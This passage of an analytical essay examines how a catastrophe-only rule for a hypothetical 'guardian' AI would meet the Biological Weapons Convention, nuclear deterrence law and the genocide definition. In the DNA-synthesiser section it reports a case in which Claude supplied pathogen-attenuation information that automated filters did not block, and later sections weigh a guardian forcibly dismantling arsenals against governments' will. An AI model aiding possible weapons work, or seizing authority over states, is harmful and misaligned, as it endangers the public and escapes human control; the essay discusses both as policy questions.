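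The definition has advantages for people writing a guardian's rules. It needs no list of forbidden outcomes, and it treats catastrophe as a matter of degree. But it depends on what those people assume about the baseline. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that they judge catastrophe from the designer's perspective, with a single set of preferences. Their definition makes sense only if the baseline is better than the orthogonal value. They expect this on the grounds that past human activity has improved the world and future activity will continue to do so. In their simple grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 points of the baseline come from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

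They treat exceptions as contrived, and for a designer who likes the world as it is, they probably are. A prisoner in a labour camp might reasonably disagree. If a guardian's AI dissolved the state that runs the camp, the prisoner would see it as a rescue, even though the ruler would see his life's work undone. The formula can give an answer for either of them, but the authors must first choose whose preferences to enter.

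Because performance is an expected value, the definition also determines how to treat risk. An AI with a 1% chance of reducing everything to the orthogonal value and a 99% chance of changing nothing is 0.01-catastrophic, and so is an AI that is certain to destroy 1% of the difference between those two outcomes. Many people would regard the gamble as much worse. Some would forbid it at any odds, but that rule is hard to apply because nothing is perfectly safe.

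Marklund and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical work on misaligned AI, not as a rule for a guardian to enforce. If authors used it to judge a guardian, their forecasts would affect the verdict as much as their values. Suppose the world is worth 100 if things go on as they are and 0 if everything is lost, and a heavy-handed guardian would bring it to 40. Authors who expect no disaster without the guardian set the baseline at 100 and calculate that the guardian destroys 60% of it. Authors who see an even chance of losing everything without the guardian set the baseline at 50 and calculate that the same guardian destroys only 20%.

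## The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence from real politics that a catastrophe-only rule can work. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban the production of a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. In March 2025, the UN Secretary-General urged the nine countries still outside it to join (Global Issues, *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’*, 2025), and Kiribati joined that May. The convention still had 189 parties in November 2026, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). The eight countries outside it are Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria.

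The parties include liberal democracies, monarchies, theocracies and one-party states. Several governments openly rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence, but none openly claims a right to use disease as a weapon, and those accused of preparing to do so deny it. People also support the ban for different reasons, such as a soldier's code of honour, a religious duty to the sick, or the laws of war that protect civilians. This looks very much like an overlapping consensus. It has probably had practical effects too. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, credits the convention with a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared.

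If agreement on a forbidden outcome ever leaves rule-writers with little to decide, it should do so for biological weapons. But governments may have given up weapons they did not much want. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit group, notes that biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating but also slow and unpredictable. Rawls's test for a real consensus is whether people would keep to a principle after the balance of power shifted in their favour. Nobody knows how many states would keep to the ban if they learned to make a reliable biological weapon.

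### What Article I forbids

Under Article I, no party may ever develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless their type and amount are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does. The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

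The treaty defines what it forbids by purpose rather than by a list of microbes, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the ban covers everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A company may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but an army may not grow the same bacterium in the same equipment to fill shells. The quantity helps to show the purpose, because keeping a thousand times more than its vaccine tests need suggests that a laboratory has some other use in mind.

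The criterion covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered or designed. Biologists were just learning to move genes between organisms when the convention opened for signature, so a list of banned agents from that year would now be badly out of date. A rule with the same breadth would be useful in a safety specification, since a guardian AI will also meet dangers that the specification's authors never imagined.

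But a rule about purposes requires someone to judge them, and the convention leaves that mostly to each government. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can send experts when a state reports the use of a biological weapon, but this does not help find a programme that has not yet used one. The convention has no inspectors of its own. Its entire 2023 budget was $2.1 million, according to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, and covered the parties' meetings and a four-person support unit.

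### Where defence ends

Because Article I allows "protective" work, a state may study dangerous agents to design vaccines, detectors and masks against them. Knowing what an attack would be like helps a state prepare for it, but some research into this is hard to tell apart from planning an attack.

The United States ran into this problem with Project Clear Vision. Between 1997 and 2000, the Battelle Memorial Institute, under contract to the CIA, studied how well a Soviet-designed bomblet would spread germs. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001. US officials called it defensive because its aim was to understand a threat. Critics answered that the treaty's exception for protective purposes covers agents and toxins but not weapons and delivery equipment. A defender of the project can reply that a bomblet made for study is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Both readings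 fit the text, and no court or panel has the authority to choose between them.

A larger dispute broke out in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said that the laboratories worked on public health. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, where its proposal for an investigation won two votes, with three against and ten abstentions. Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the accusations as disinformation in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). His description seems right, but the convention's procedures led only to a political vote, without a finding about the purpose of the laboratories' work.

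Newer technology makes peaceful research even harder to distinguish from weapons work. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* asks whether work on devices that alter brain function is "peaceful" research or preparation for a weapon. It argues that the treaty's language lets governments condemn malicious products and outcomes but does not address the earlier activities that make them possible. A guardian AI would have to act during those earlier activities, because it may be too late once a finished weapon exists.

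Nobody in these disputes defends germ warfare. The disputes resemble Sunstein's example of people who all condemn murder but disagree about abortion, except that here people disagree largely about facts and motives.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the convention's three official depositaries. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or more than 100 according to a US official's remarks in the New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme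 existed, but the same US official says that Russia never properly declared it over and that Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying it ever existed.

This supports Leibo and colleagues' warning that people can sign up to a norm without believing in it. But the secrecy shows that Soviet leaders saw no way to defend the programme in public, so the norm had some force even with them, though not enough to make them stop. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before moving to the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, they had no easy way to learn otherwise.

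After the Cold War the parties tried to fill this gap. In 1991 they set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification methods. Among other things, the experts had to judge how well each method could tell forbidden activities from permitted ones, and how it would affect research and industry. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed. A 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new international organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

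The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a state could hide a weapons programme in a small or undeclared facility. They also thought inspectors might expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. And they feared the deal would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted relaxed in return.

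The draft's supporters, including the European Union, accepted that it could not guarantee detection. They argued that declarations and visits would still make cheating harder, and that years of them would establish what was normal, making a suspicious site easier to notice. Some thought the text already conceded too much to American concerns. Without the United States, the negotiations stopped.

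Both sides condemned biological weapons, and both had reasonable arguments. They disagreed about how often inspectors would succeed and how much commercial and military secrecy a country should give up for a modest gain in safety. Two people writing a guardian's specification might likewise differ in their forecasts and in how they rank their values.

The ban is still hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the total against the records, but a microbe can multiply from a tiny sample. Equipment that makes medicine can also make weapons, and Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe this makes true verification impossible.

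### An AI system to verify the ban

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists after more than two decades of American resistance. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. Fluegel saw a political opening, although no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem by itself.

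Trump's proposal for a guardian had hardly any content. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan to go with it. Trump also blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, a disputed claim about its origin, and condemned risky research on man-made pathogens. A rule against reckless research would differ from the convention, which forbids work with a hostile purpose but not accidents during honest research. An AI enforcing such a rule would need a standard for recklessness, and the parties to the convention have never agreed on one.

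The United States gave its fullest explanation on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, trace the source of an outbreak and improve the screening of DNA orders. The Trench notes that DiNanno mentioned effective verification measures only in his final paragraph and did not connect them to AI. The speakers also avoided questions about how anyone would check that such a system worked. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that the parties' formal annual meeting opened and closed that same day because Russia raised procedural objections.

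No such system had appeared by late 2026. When the parties' working group on strengthening the convention met that August, the only working paper submitted before the session came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The old arguments continued:

- In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted to include Article X, on sharing biology for peaceful ends.
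- Governments were still split over whether every verification measure must be legally binding.
- In August India asked that any verification arrangement treat all parties equally and without discrimination.

By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of their draft report, but the group works by consensus, and any state can withdraw its consent until all of them adopt the whole text. The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. On verification, the draft provides at most for another working group, which a conference in 2027 would set up.

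AI might still help with one of the objections from 2001, that a human inspector who visits a drug factory learns its secrets and can sell them. A program could in principle examine the factory's records on a sealed computer and report only whether it found a violation. This would make inspection less intrusive if both the factory and the foreign government trusted the program. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as a violation and whose records the program may read. They refused each other that access in 2001, and they could refuse it again even if the inspection were less intrusive.

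### A DNA synthesiser that refuses orders

DiNanno's idea about DNA orders is the part of the American list closest to a working guardian. Every DNA synthesiser, the machine that Dalrymple and colleagues used as an example, could contain a guardian that refuses any order likely to help someone make a biological weapon. Practically every government would endorse that rule, but the guardian's programmers would still have to turn it into something a machine can apply.

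The guardian's programmers need a list of forbidden agents or another way to identify them. They cannot copy a list from the convention, which deliberately names no agents. If they list the genes of known pathogens, the guardian will miss new threats. The chair of the August 2026 session warned delegates about recent reports of AI designing viruses that do not exist in nature. The programmers could instead train a model to estimate how dangerous an unfamiliar sequence is, but they would have to choose a cut-off for refusing orders. Suppose that customers place 100,000 orders a year and ten of them are malicious. With a strict cut-off, the guardian stops nine of the ten and also refuses about 1,000 honest orders. With a looser one, it stops six and refuses about 100. The strict cut-off therefore stops three more malicious orders but refuses about 900 more honest ones, and some of those refusals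 will delay research on real diseases. The convention offers no guidance on whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

The rule-writers must also decide which laboratories to exempt, since vaccine developers have good reason to order sequences from dangerous pathogens. Exempting laboratories that their governments certify would protect against terrorists and lone criminals but not against state programmes, which were the convention's original target. Biopreparat had a civilian cover and the full backing of the Soviet government, so it would easily have been certified.

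If the programmers don't trust governments, they have to judge customers themselves. Paxton describes how Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried something similar. In September 2026 it published its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. To assess a user's intent, the company considered technical signs, such as whether the work involved pathogens with pandemic potential, together with the user's country, the credibility of the institution, the maturity of the research and any attempt to hide the user's identity or location.

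Those are sensible clues, and an investigator would probably use most of them. They also put new laboratories in poor or unpopular countries at a disadvantage, whatever their purpose. A synthesiser that relied on them would take sides in one of the convention's oldest disputes. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and technology. Exporting countries stress their sovereign authority to restrict transfers that could contribute to a weapon, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). If a synthesiser in Tehran refuses an order that the same model in Boston would accept, the guardian's designers have in effect imposed an export control, using software to settle a question on which diplomats have failed to agree for decades.

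Dual-use research, which can serve either medicine or weapons, is harder still. In one of Anthropic's cases, the user's project was explicitly about attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen and is a common step in making vaccines. Claude supplied the information, and Anthropic's automatic filters did not block it. Yet Anthropic counted the case among activities that could contribute to a weapon. A stricter guardian would have refused this user, along with any vaccine researchers who made the same request. According to Paxton, the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

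The argument for a catastrophe-only rule still holds against some of these objections. Keeping smallpox sequences away from anonymous customers doesn't require a theory of justice, and a panel of scientists could maintain a short core list without much controversy. Most mistaken refusals would cause a delay of only a few days if a human reviewer could correct them. The guardian exercises more discretion as it moves from that core list to judging unfamiliar sequences and unfamiliar people. Limiting the rule to the core list would keep that discretion small, but it would leave out the designed pathogens that worry many experts most.

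### Which choices the ban fixed

Any catastrophe-only rule involves five choices, and the one the convention settles most firmly is which outcome to forbid. Governments that disagree about much else agree that nobody may use disease as a weapon.

The convention also works without a size threshold, because it forbids a kind of weapon, however many people that weapon could kill. A vial of toxin meant for one politician violates Article I just as a stockpile meant for a city does, while a natural epidemic that kills millions does not. This is a useful model for authors who want to avoid arguing about numbers, but a guardian that enforced the ban in full would have to pursue small plots as well as large ones, so it would no longer be restricted to catastrophes.

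The parties have only partly settled the probability trigger. A state breaks the rule by holding agents with no peaceful purpose, however unlikely it is to use them. But the parties have not set a limit on acceptable risk for honest research that might go wrong, or agreed how much suspicion justifies an investigation. The International Science Council (2025) has proposed a set of trigger scenarios and a way to classify biological incidents, in a framework that it says would respect state sovereignty.

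The parties agreed that each state is responsible for its own programmes, must not help anyone else acquire biological weapons, and must prevent their development on its territory. But whether an act violates the ban usually depends on its purpose, and the parties never agreed on who decides what that purpose was.

Governments have made the least progress on enforcement scope. The convention gives no outside body the right to enter a laboratory, read its records or stop its work, and a guardian AI with authority across borders would need all three rights. Since VEREX began in 1991, governments have discussed who might be allowed even to inspect laboratories.

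## Nuclear weapons

Governments condemn nuclear war about as widely as they condemn germ warfare, but have never agreed to give up nuclear weapons. Nine countries have nuclear arsenals, and 33 others, known as umbrella states, rely on an ally's arsenal for protection. In November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They announced no cuts to their arsenals. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the US and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600.

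The leaders may well have meant what they signed. Many people who dread nuclear war believe that the weapons prevent it, while many others believe they will eventually cause it. Anyone who writes a rule against nuclear catastrophe has to decide what to do about the weapons, and so has to take a position on which group is right.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, received two questions about nuclear weapons in the 1990s. The World Health Organization asked whether their use in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* recounts that the Court held by eleven votes to three that it could not give that opinion. The UN General Assembly asked more broadly whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons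 "in any circumstance". The Court accepted this question by thirteen votes to one and replied on 8 July 1996. Its advisory opinions carry authority but do not bind states.

Fourteen judges voted on each part of the reply. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an official summary, records these results:

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule of international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
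| No rule prohibits it completely and universally | 11–3 |
| Any threat or use that breaks the UN Charter's limits on force is unlawful | 14–0 |
| Any threat or use must also respect the laws of war | 14–0 |
| Threat or use would generally break the laws of war, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence | 7–7, carried by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion | 14–0 |

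The judges tied because two principles they all accepted were in conflict. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and needless suffering. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules. But it also recognised every state's right to survive, and a government facing destruction might have no other way to save its country. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships far out at sea might harm few civilians. The Court concluded that it did not know enough to call every use unlawful.

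The seven judges who voted against the tied finding did so for different reasons. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone thought every use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Gilbert Guillaume of France thought that no rule could take away a state's last means of survival. Rosalyn Higgins of Britain objected to leaving the question open, and Shigeru Oda of Japan thought the Court should never have taken the case. The seven who voted in favour were divided too. Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a country whose existence was threatened. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, thought it very rash to put a state's survival above humanity's without hesitation.

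These judges shared most of the principles but could not agree on a result, the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. Weeramantry traced the basic restraints on warfare to Hindu, Buddhist, Chinese, Jewish, Islamic, African and modern European traditions, a very broad overlapping consensus. But that consensus did not settle what a state may do when the alternative is its own destruction.

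Even Stephen Schwebel of the United States, the most forceful defender of deterrence on the bench, held that no state could lawfully use nuclear weapons on a scale that killed many millions indiscriminately. A catastrophe-only rule would list that outcome. But he also pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq may have held back its chemical and biological weapons because it understood an American warning as a nuclear threat. He called that threat "not only eminently lawful but intensely desirable".

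### Two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarming. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry.

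Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those without the bomb gained access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. India has long objected that the treaty discriminates between countries based on when they first tested a nuclear weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and chose a cutoff date that allowed both of them to keep their weapons.

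Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference failed on 22 May, the third failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). One important obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran had already promised this when it joined the treaty. But the United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran objected because the drafters had removed a passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Both governments professed the same rule but disagreed about who was breaking it and what other states may do to enforce it.

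Many countries without nuclear weapons came to believe that the five nuclear-weapon states would never disarm under Article VI. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN, and it took effect in January 2021. All members make the same promises. Under Article 1, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), they agree "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, to use or threaten to use them, or to host another country's. The treaty's supporters don't expect it to remove any warheads by itself. They hope it will "further delegitimize" the weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* puts it, and strengthen the norm against using them.

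By November 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), according to *The status of the TPNW* by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the treaty. None of the 101 has nuclear weapons. All 54 African states support the treaty, while 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose it. Of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, 29 are European. Countries harmed by nuclear weapons do not always support the ban. Japan, the only country attacked with them, relies on American protection and has not joined. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 bombs, have not joined either.

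When the UN adopted the treaty in 2017, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join. They argued that it was incompatible with deterrence, which they said had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* adds that opponents consider the treaty divisive and fear that it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the ban treaty have not softened their position. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted the declaration by consensus, along with nine decisions,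 and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons, but did not settle its long-term funding.

Whether "nearly everyone" supports a ban depends partly on whether one counts states or people. The Ban Monitor classes 71% of states as supportive, but the nine nuclear-armed states have almost half the world's people, and together with the umbrella states they have a little over half. Judges at the International Court of Justice disagreed on the same point in 1996. Schwebel gave weight to the power and population of the states that practised deterrence. Shi Jiuyong of China answered that states are equal in law and that only a small share of them relied on deterrence. Anyone basing a specification on near-universal agreement would have to choose between these methods, because they give different answers about nuclear weapons.

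New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, leaving them without a bilateral limit on their arsenals for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the limits and that no negotiations had begun by December.

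The United States wants China in the next agreement. China refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At Shenzhen the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Kimball notes that in 2022 their governments, with Britain and France, issued the same sentence about nuclear war along with the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated the sentence in 2026 but omitted the goal.

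### Deterrence and its critics

Defenders of deterrence argue that nobody attacks a country that can destroy the attacker in return. This works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, so several countries keep some of theirs on submarines. The great powers fought two world wars within thirty years. Since 1945 they have fought through allies and proxies but avoided another war on that scale.

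Countries would still know how to build nuclear weapons after giving them up. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a disarmed world a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly. He argued that any serious crisis would then start a race to rearm, and the winner would be tempted to strike before the others had finished. Umbrella states also say that American protection is why they have not built their own weapons, and that withdrawing it could therefore create new nuclear powers.

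Abolitionists reply that deterrence has to work through every crisis and equipment fault for as long as the weapons exist. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, but another officer might not have. Nuclear weapons also failed to deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces in 1973, or Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Peace among the great powers has other possible causes, such as trade and the memory of the world wars. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, as telling the prohibition treaty's review conference that total elimination is "the only guarantee" against further use, though if Schelling was right, even elimination would not fully guarantee this.

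Abolitionists also object that the soot and fallout from a large nuclear war would reach countries that have no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed ally and no say in the decision. A Polish government that relies on American weapons accepts a share of this danger in return for protection from Russia, but a government in Lesotho faces the danger with little such protection.

The historical record is not enough to show which policy is safer. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is about 67%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favor the lower figure only slightly. Over the next century, though, the chance of nuclear war would be about 39% at the higher rate and under 10% at the lower.

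### An invented comparison

Suppose that under deterrence there is a 0.5% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. Disarmament reduces that chance to 0.1% rather than zero, because some country might still rebuild its arsenal in secret. But without the fear of nuclear retaliation, there is also a 2% chance each year of a conventional war that kills 50 million. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that deterrence prevents all conventional wars of that size. The last row shows the result if the conventional risk is 10% instead.

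| Policy | Yearly chance of nuclear war | Yearly chance of large conventional war | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.5% | 0 | 5 million |
| Disarmament | 0.1% | 2% | 1 million + 1 million = 2 million |
| Disarmament, higher conventional risk | 0.1% | 10% | 1 million + 5 million = 6 million |

The ranking changes when the conventional risk passes 8%, the point at which both policies result in 5 million expected deaths a year. Someone who puts the risk at 6% would favour disarmament, and someone who puts it at 10% would favour deterrence. Neither has much evidence for their estimate, since the world has never given up its nuclear weapons.

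Agreement on the figures would not end the dispute either. Even in the last row, nuclear war is a fifth as likely under disarmament as under deterrence. Someone who thinks civilisation could recover from 50 million deaths but perhaps not from a billion may prefer disarmament, with 6 million expected deaths, to deterrence, with 5 million. Deterrence means accepting a small chance of the worst war in exchange for a much lower chance of a lesser one, and reasonable people disagree about whether that exchange is worthwhile.

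The wording of a catastrophe-only rule can determine whether a guardian favours nuclear disarmament, even if nobody mentions deterrence when writing it. If the size threshold is 100 million deaths, the rule doesn't cover the conventional war. A guardian that minimises the remaining expected deaths then favours disarmament (1 million deaths against 5 million), however likely the conventional war is. If the threshold is 10 million, the rule covers both wars and the answer depends on the forecast again. An engineer who chose 100 million because it is a round number could therefore settle, for the guardian, one of the main arguments in international security.

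A rule triggered by probability can forbid every available policy. If the guardian must stop any policy with more than a 0.2% yearly chance of killing at least 10 million people, it has to forbid nuclear deterrence because of the risk of nuclear war and disarmament because of the risk of conventional war. The world must have one policy or the other, so the guardian would need some way to rank the two risks.

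### What to do about existing arsenals

A guardian told to prevent deaths from mass-casualty weapons would start in a world with more than ten thousand nuclear warheads. Its rules could require it to dismantle the warheads, block only their use, or leave states alone.

A guardian AI that dismantled nuclear weapons by force would be acting on the abolitionists' forecast and taking the decision away from governments. Even the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons binds only the states that join it, and a member can leave with a year's notice. If the guardian respected a similar right to leave, it would have to let a country rebuild its arsenal; otherwise, it would have more authority over national defence than governments have ever given an international body.

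Getting from thousands of warheads to none is dangerous too, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them while it still can. How the guardian divides the cuts among countries also matters. If it removed 600 warheads each from the United States, Russia and China, China would have almost none left while the other two would still have thousands. If it removed the same percentage from each, the larger arsenals would keep their lead until the end.

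A guardian could limit itself to dismantling warheads for governments that ask it to. This would respect sovereignty. The prohibition treaty's members might welcome the help, since they are still discussing how to verify that a nuclear-armed state has disarmed (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). The service would be useful, but no nuclear-armed government has asked for it.

A guardian that let countries keep their nuclear weapons but was known to block any launch would disarm them in practice, even though blocking launches seems to be all that "must never be fought" requires. Deterrence depends on the belief that a country under attack could launch, so the warheads would no longer deter a conventional invasion. If Schwebel was right about Iraq, these countries might also become more exposed to chemical or biological attack, so preventing one forbidden outcome could make another on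 the same list more likely.

An unreliable guardian would favour the countries with the largest arsenals and give the others a reason to build more warheads. If it stopped 95% of warheads, a country that fired 1,000 would still land 50, while a country that fired 40 would land two.

The guardian's rules might permit retaliation and block only first use. The guardian would then need to attribute an attack within minutes, and a false alarm like the one in 1983 could lead it to allow a launch against a country that had not attacked. A first strike can also fall within the case that split the Court, as when a country losing a conventional war uses nuclear weapons to save itself. The Court could decline to decide, but a guardian must either allow the launch or stop it. If its specification does not cover the case, the default chosen by its programmers would settle the question that divided the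 fourteen judges. A guardian that blocks only what is explicitly prohibited would allow the launch, in line with Guillaume's position that states remain free where the law gives no answer. One that blocks everything unauthorised would stop it, in line with Weeramantry's position.

Exempting states avoids these confrontations and is the option governments would most readily accept. At Shenzhen the three leaders also agreed, in a passage aimed at the International Criminal Court, that "the principle of state consent" was of paramount importance. California's AI law likewise excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A guardian with this exemption would stop a terrorist group from building a bomb but ignore the thousands of warheads that already exist. It would treat governments as entitled to decide how much risk of nuclear war to impose on everyone else.

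A rule that exempts states might still be worth having, because terrorists are harder to deter than governments. But it would need a list of exempt states. If all states are exempt, the guardian must let any government build its first bomb, which is weaker than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states are exempt, the guardian has to disarm India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. If all nine nuclear-armed states are exempt, the rule rewards the four that built weapons outside the treaty and bars Japan and Poland from ever doing the same, even if the United States stops protecting them.

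## The legal definition of genocide

Governments have never all agreed to ban nuclear weapons. They unanimously condemned genocide twice in two years, but defined it differently each time.

Resolution 96(I), which is the UN General Assembly's *The Crime of Genocide*, compares genocide to homicide: one denies a whole group the right to exist, the other an individual. Its examples are crimes against "racial, religious, political and other groups". Members adopted it on 11 December 1946 without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record (1946). Two years later they approved a treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), again with no votes against. Under Article II, people commit genocide if they do any of five things in order to destroy all or part of "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such".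 The acts are:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures to prevent births
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Political groups and "other groups" had disappeared. If unanimous condemnation left drafters little to decide, the two lists should match.

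### Who removed what

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in a 1944 book. Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Lemkin's idea included destroying a group's culture and way of life as well as killing its members. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis after the war, did not convict anyone of genocide and limited crimes against humanity to acts committed after the war began. According to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, this failure to condemn "peacetime genocide" prompted the General Assembly to act.

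A group of experts including Lemkin helped prepare a first draft in 1947, and a committee of seven states wrote another in 1948. Both drafts protected political groups and covered cultural genocide. The General Assembly's legal committee, on which every member state sits, then went through the text article by article.

The Soviet Union led the campaign to exclude political groups from the definition of genocide. In the United Nations' *Amendments to the draft convention* (1948), it proposed to describe genocide as the destruction of groups on racial, national or religious grounds. Its allies and several other governments, including Iran, Egypt and Uruguay, also wanted political groups left out. They argued that people join and leave a party as they please, so a party lacks the permanence of a nation or race. Some delegates also feared that protecting political groups would hamper governments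 fighting subversion at home.

Cuba wanted to keep political groups in the definition and to set up an international court, according to the United Nations record of the debate. France predicted that future genocides would be committed mostly on political grounds. Supporters of including political groups also pointed out that everyone agreed to protect religious groups, even though people can change their religion.

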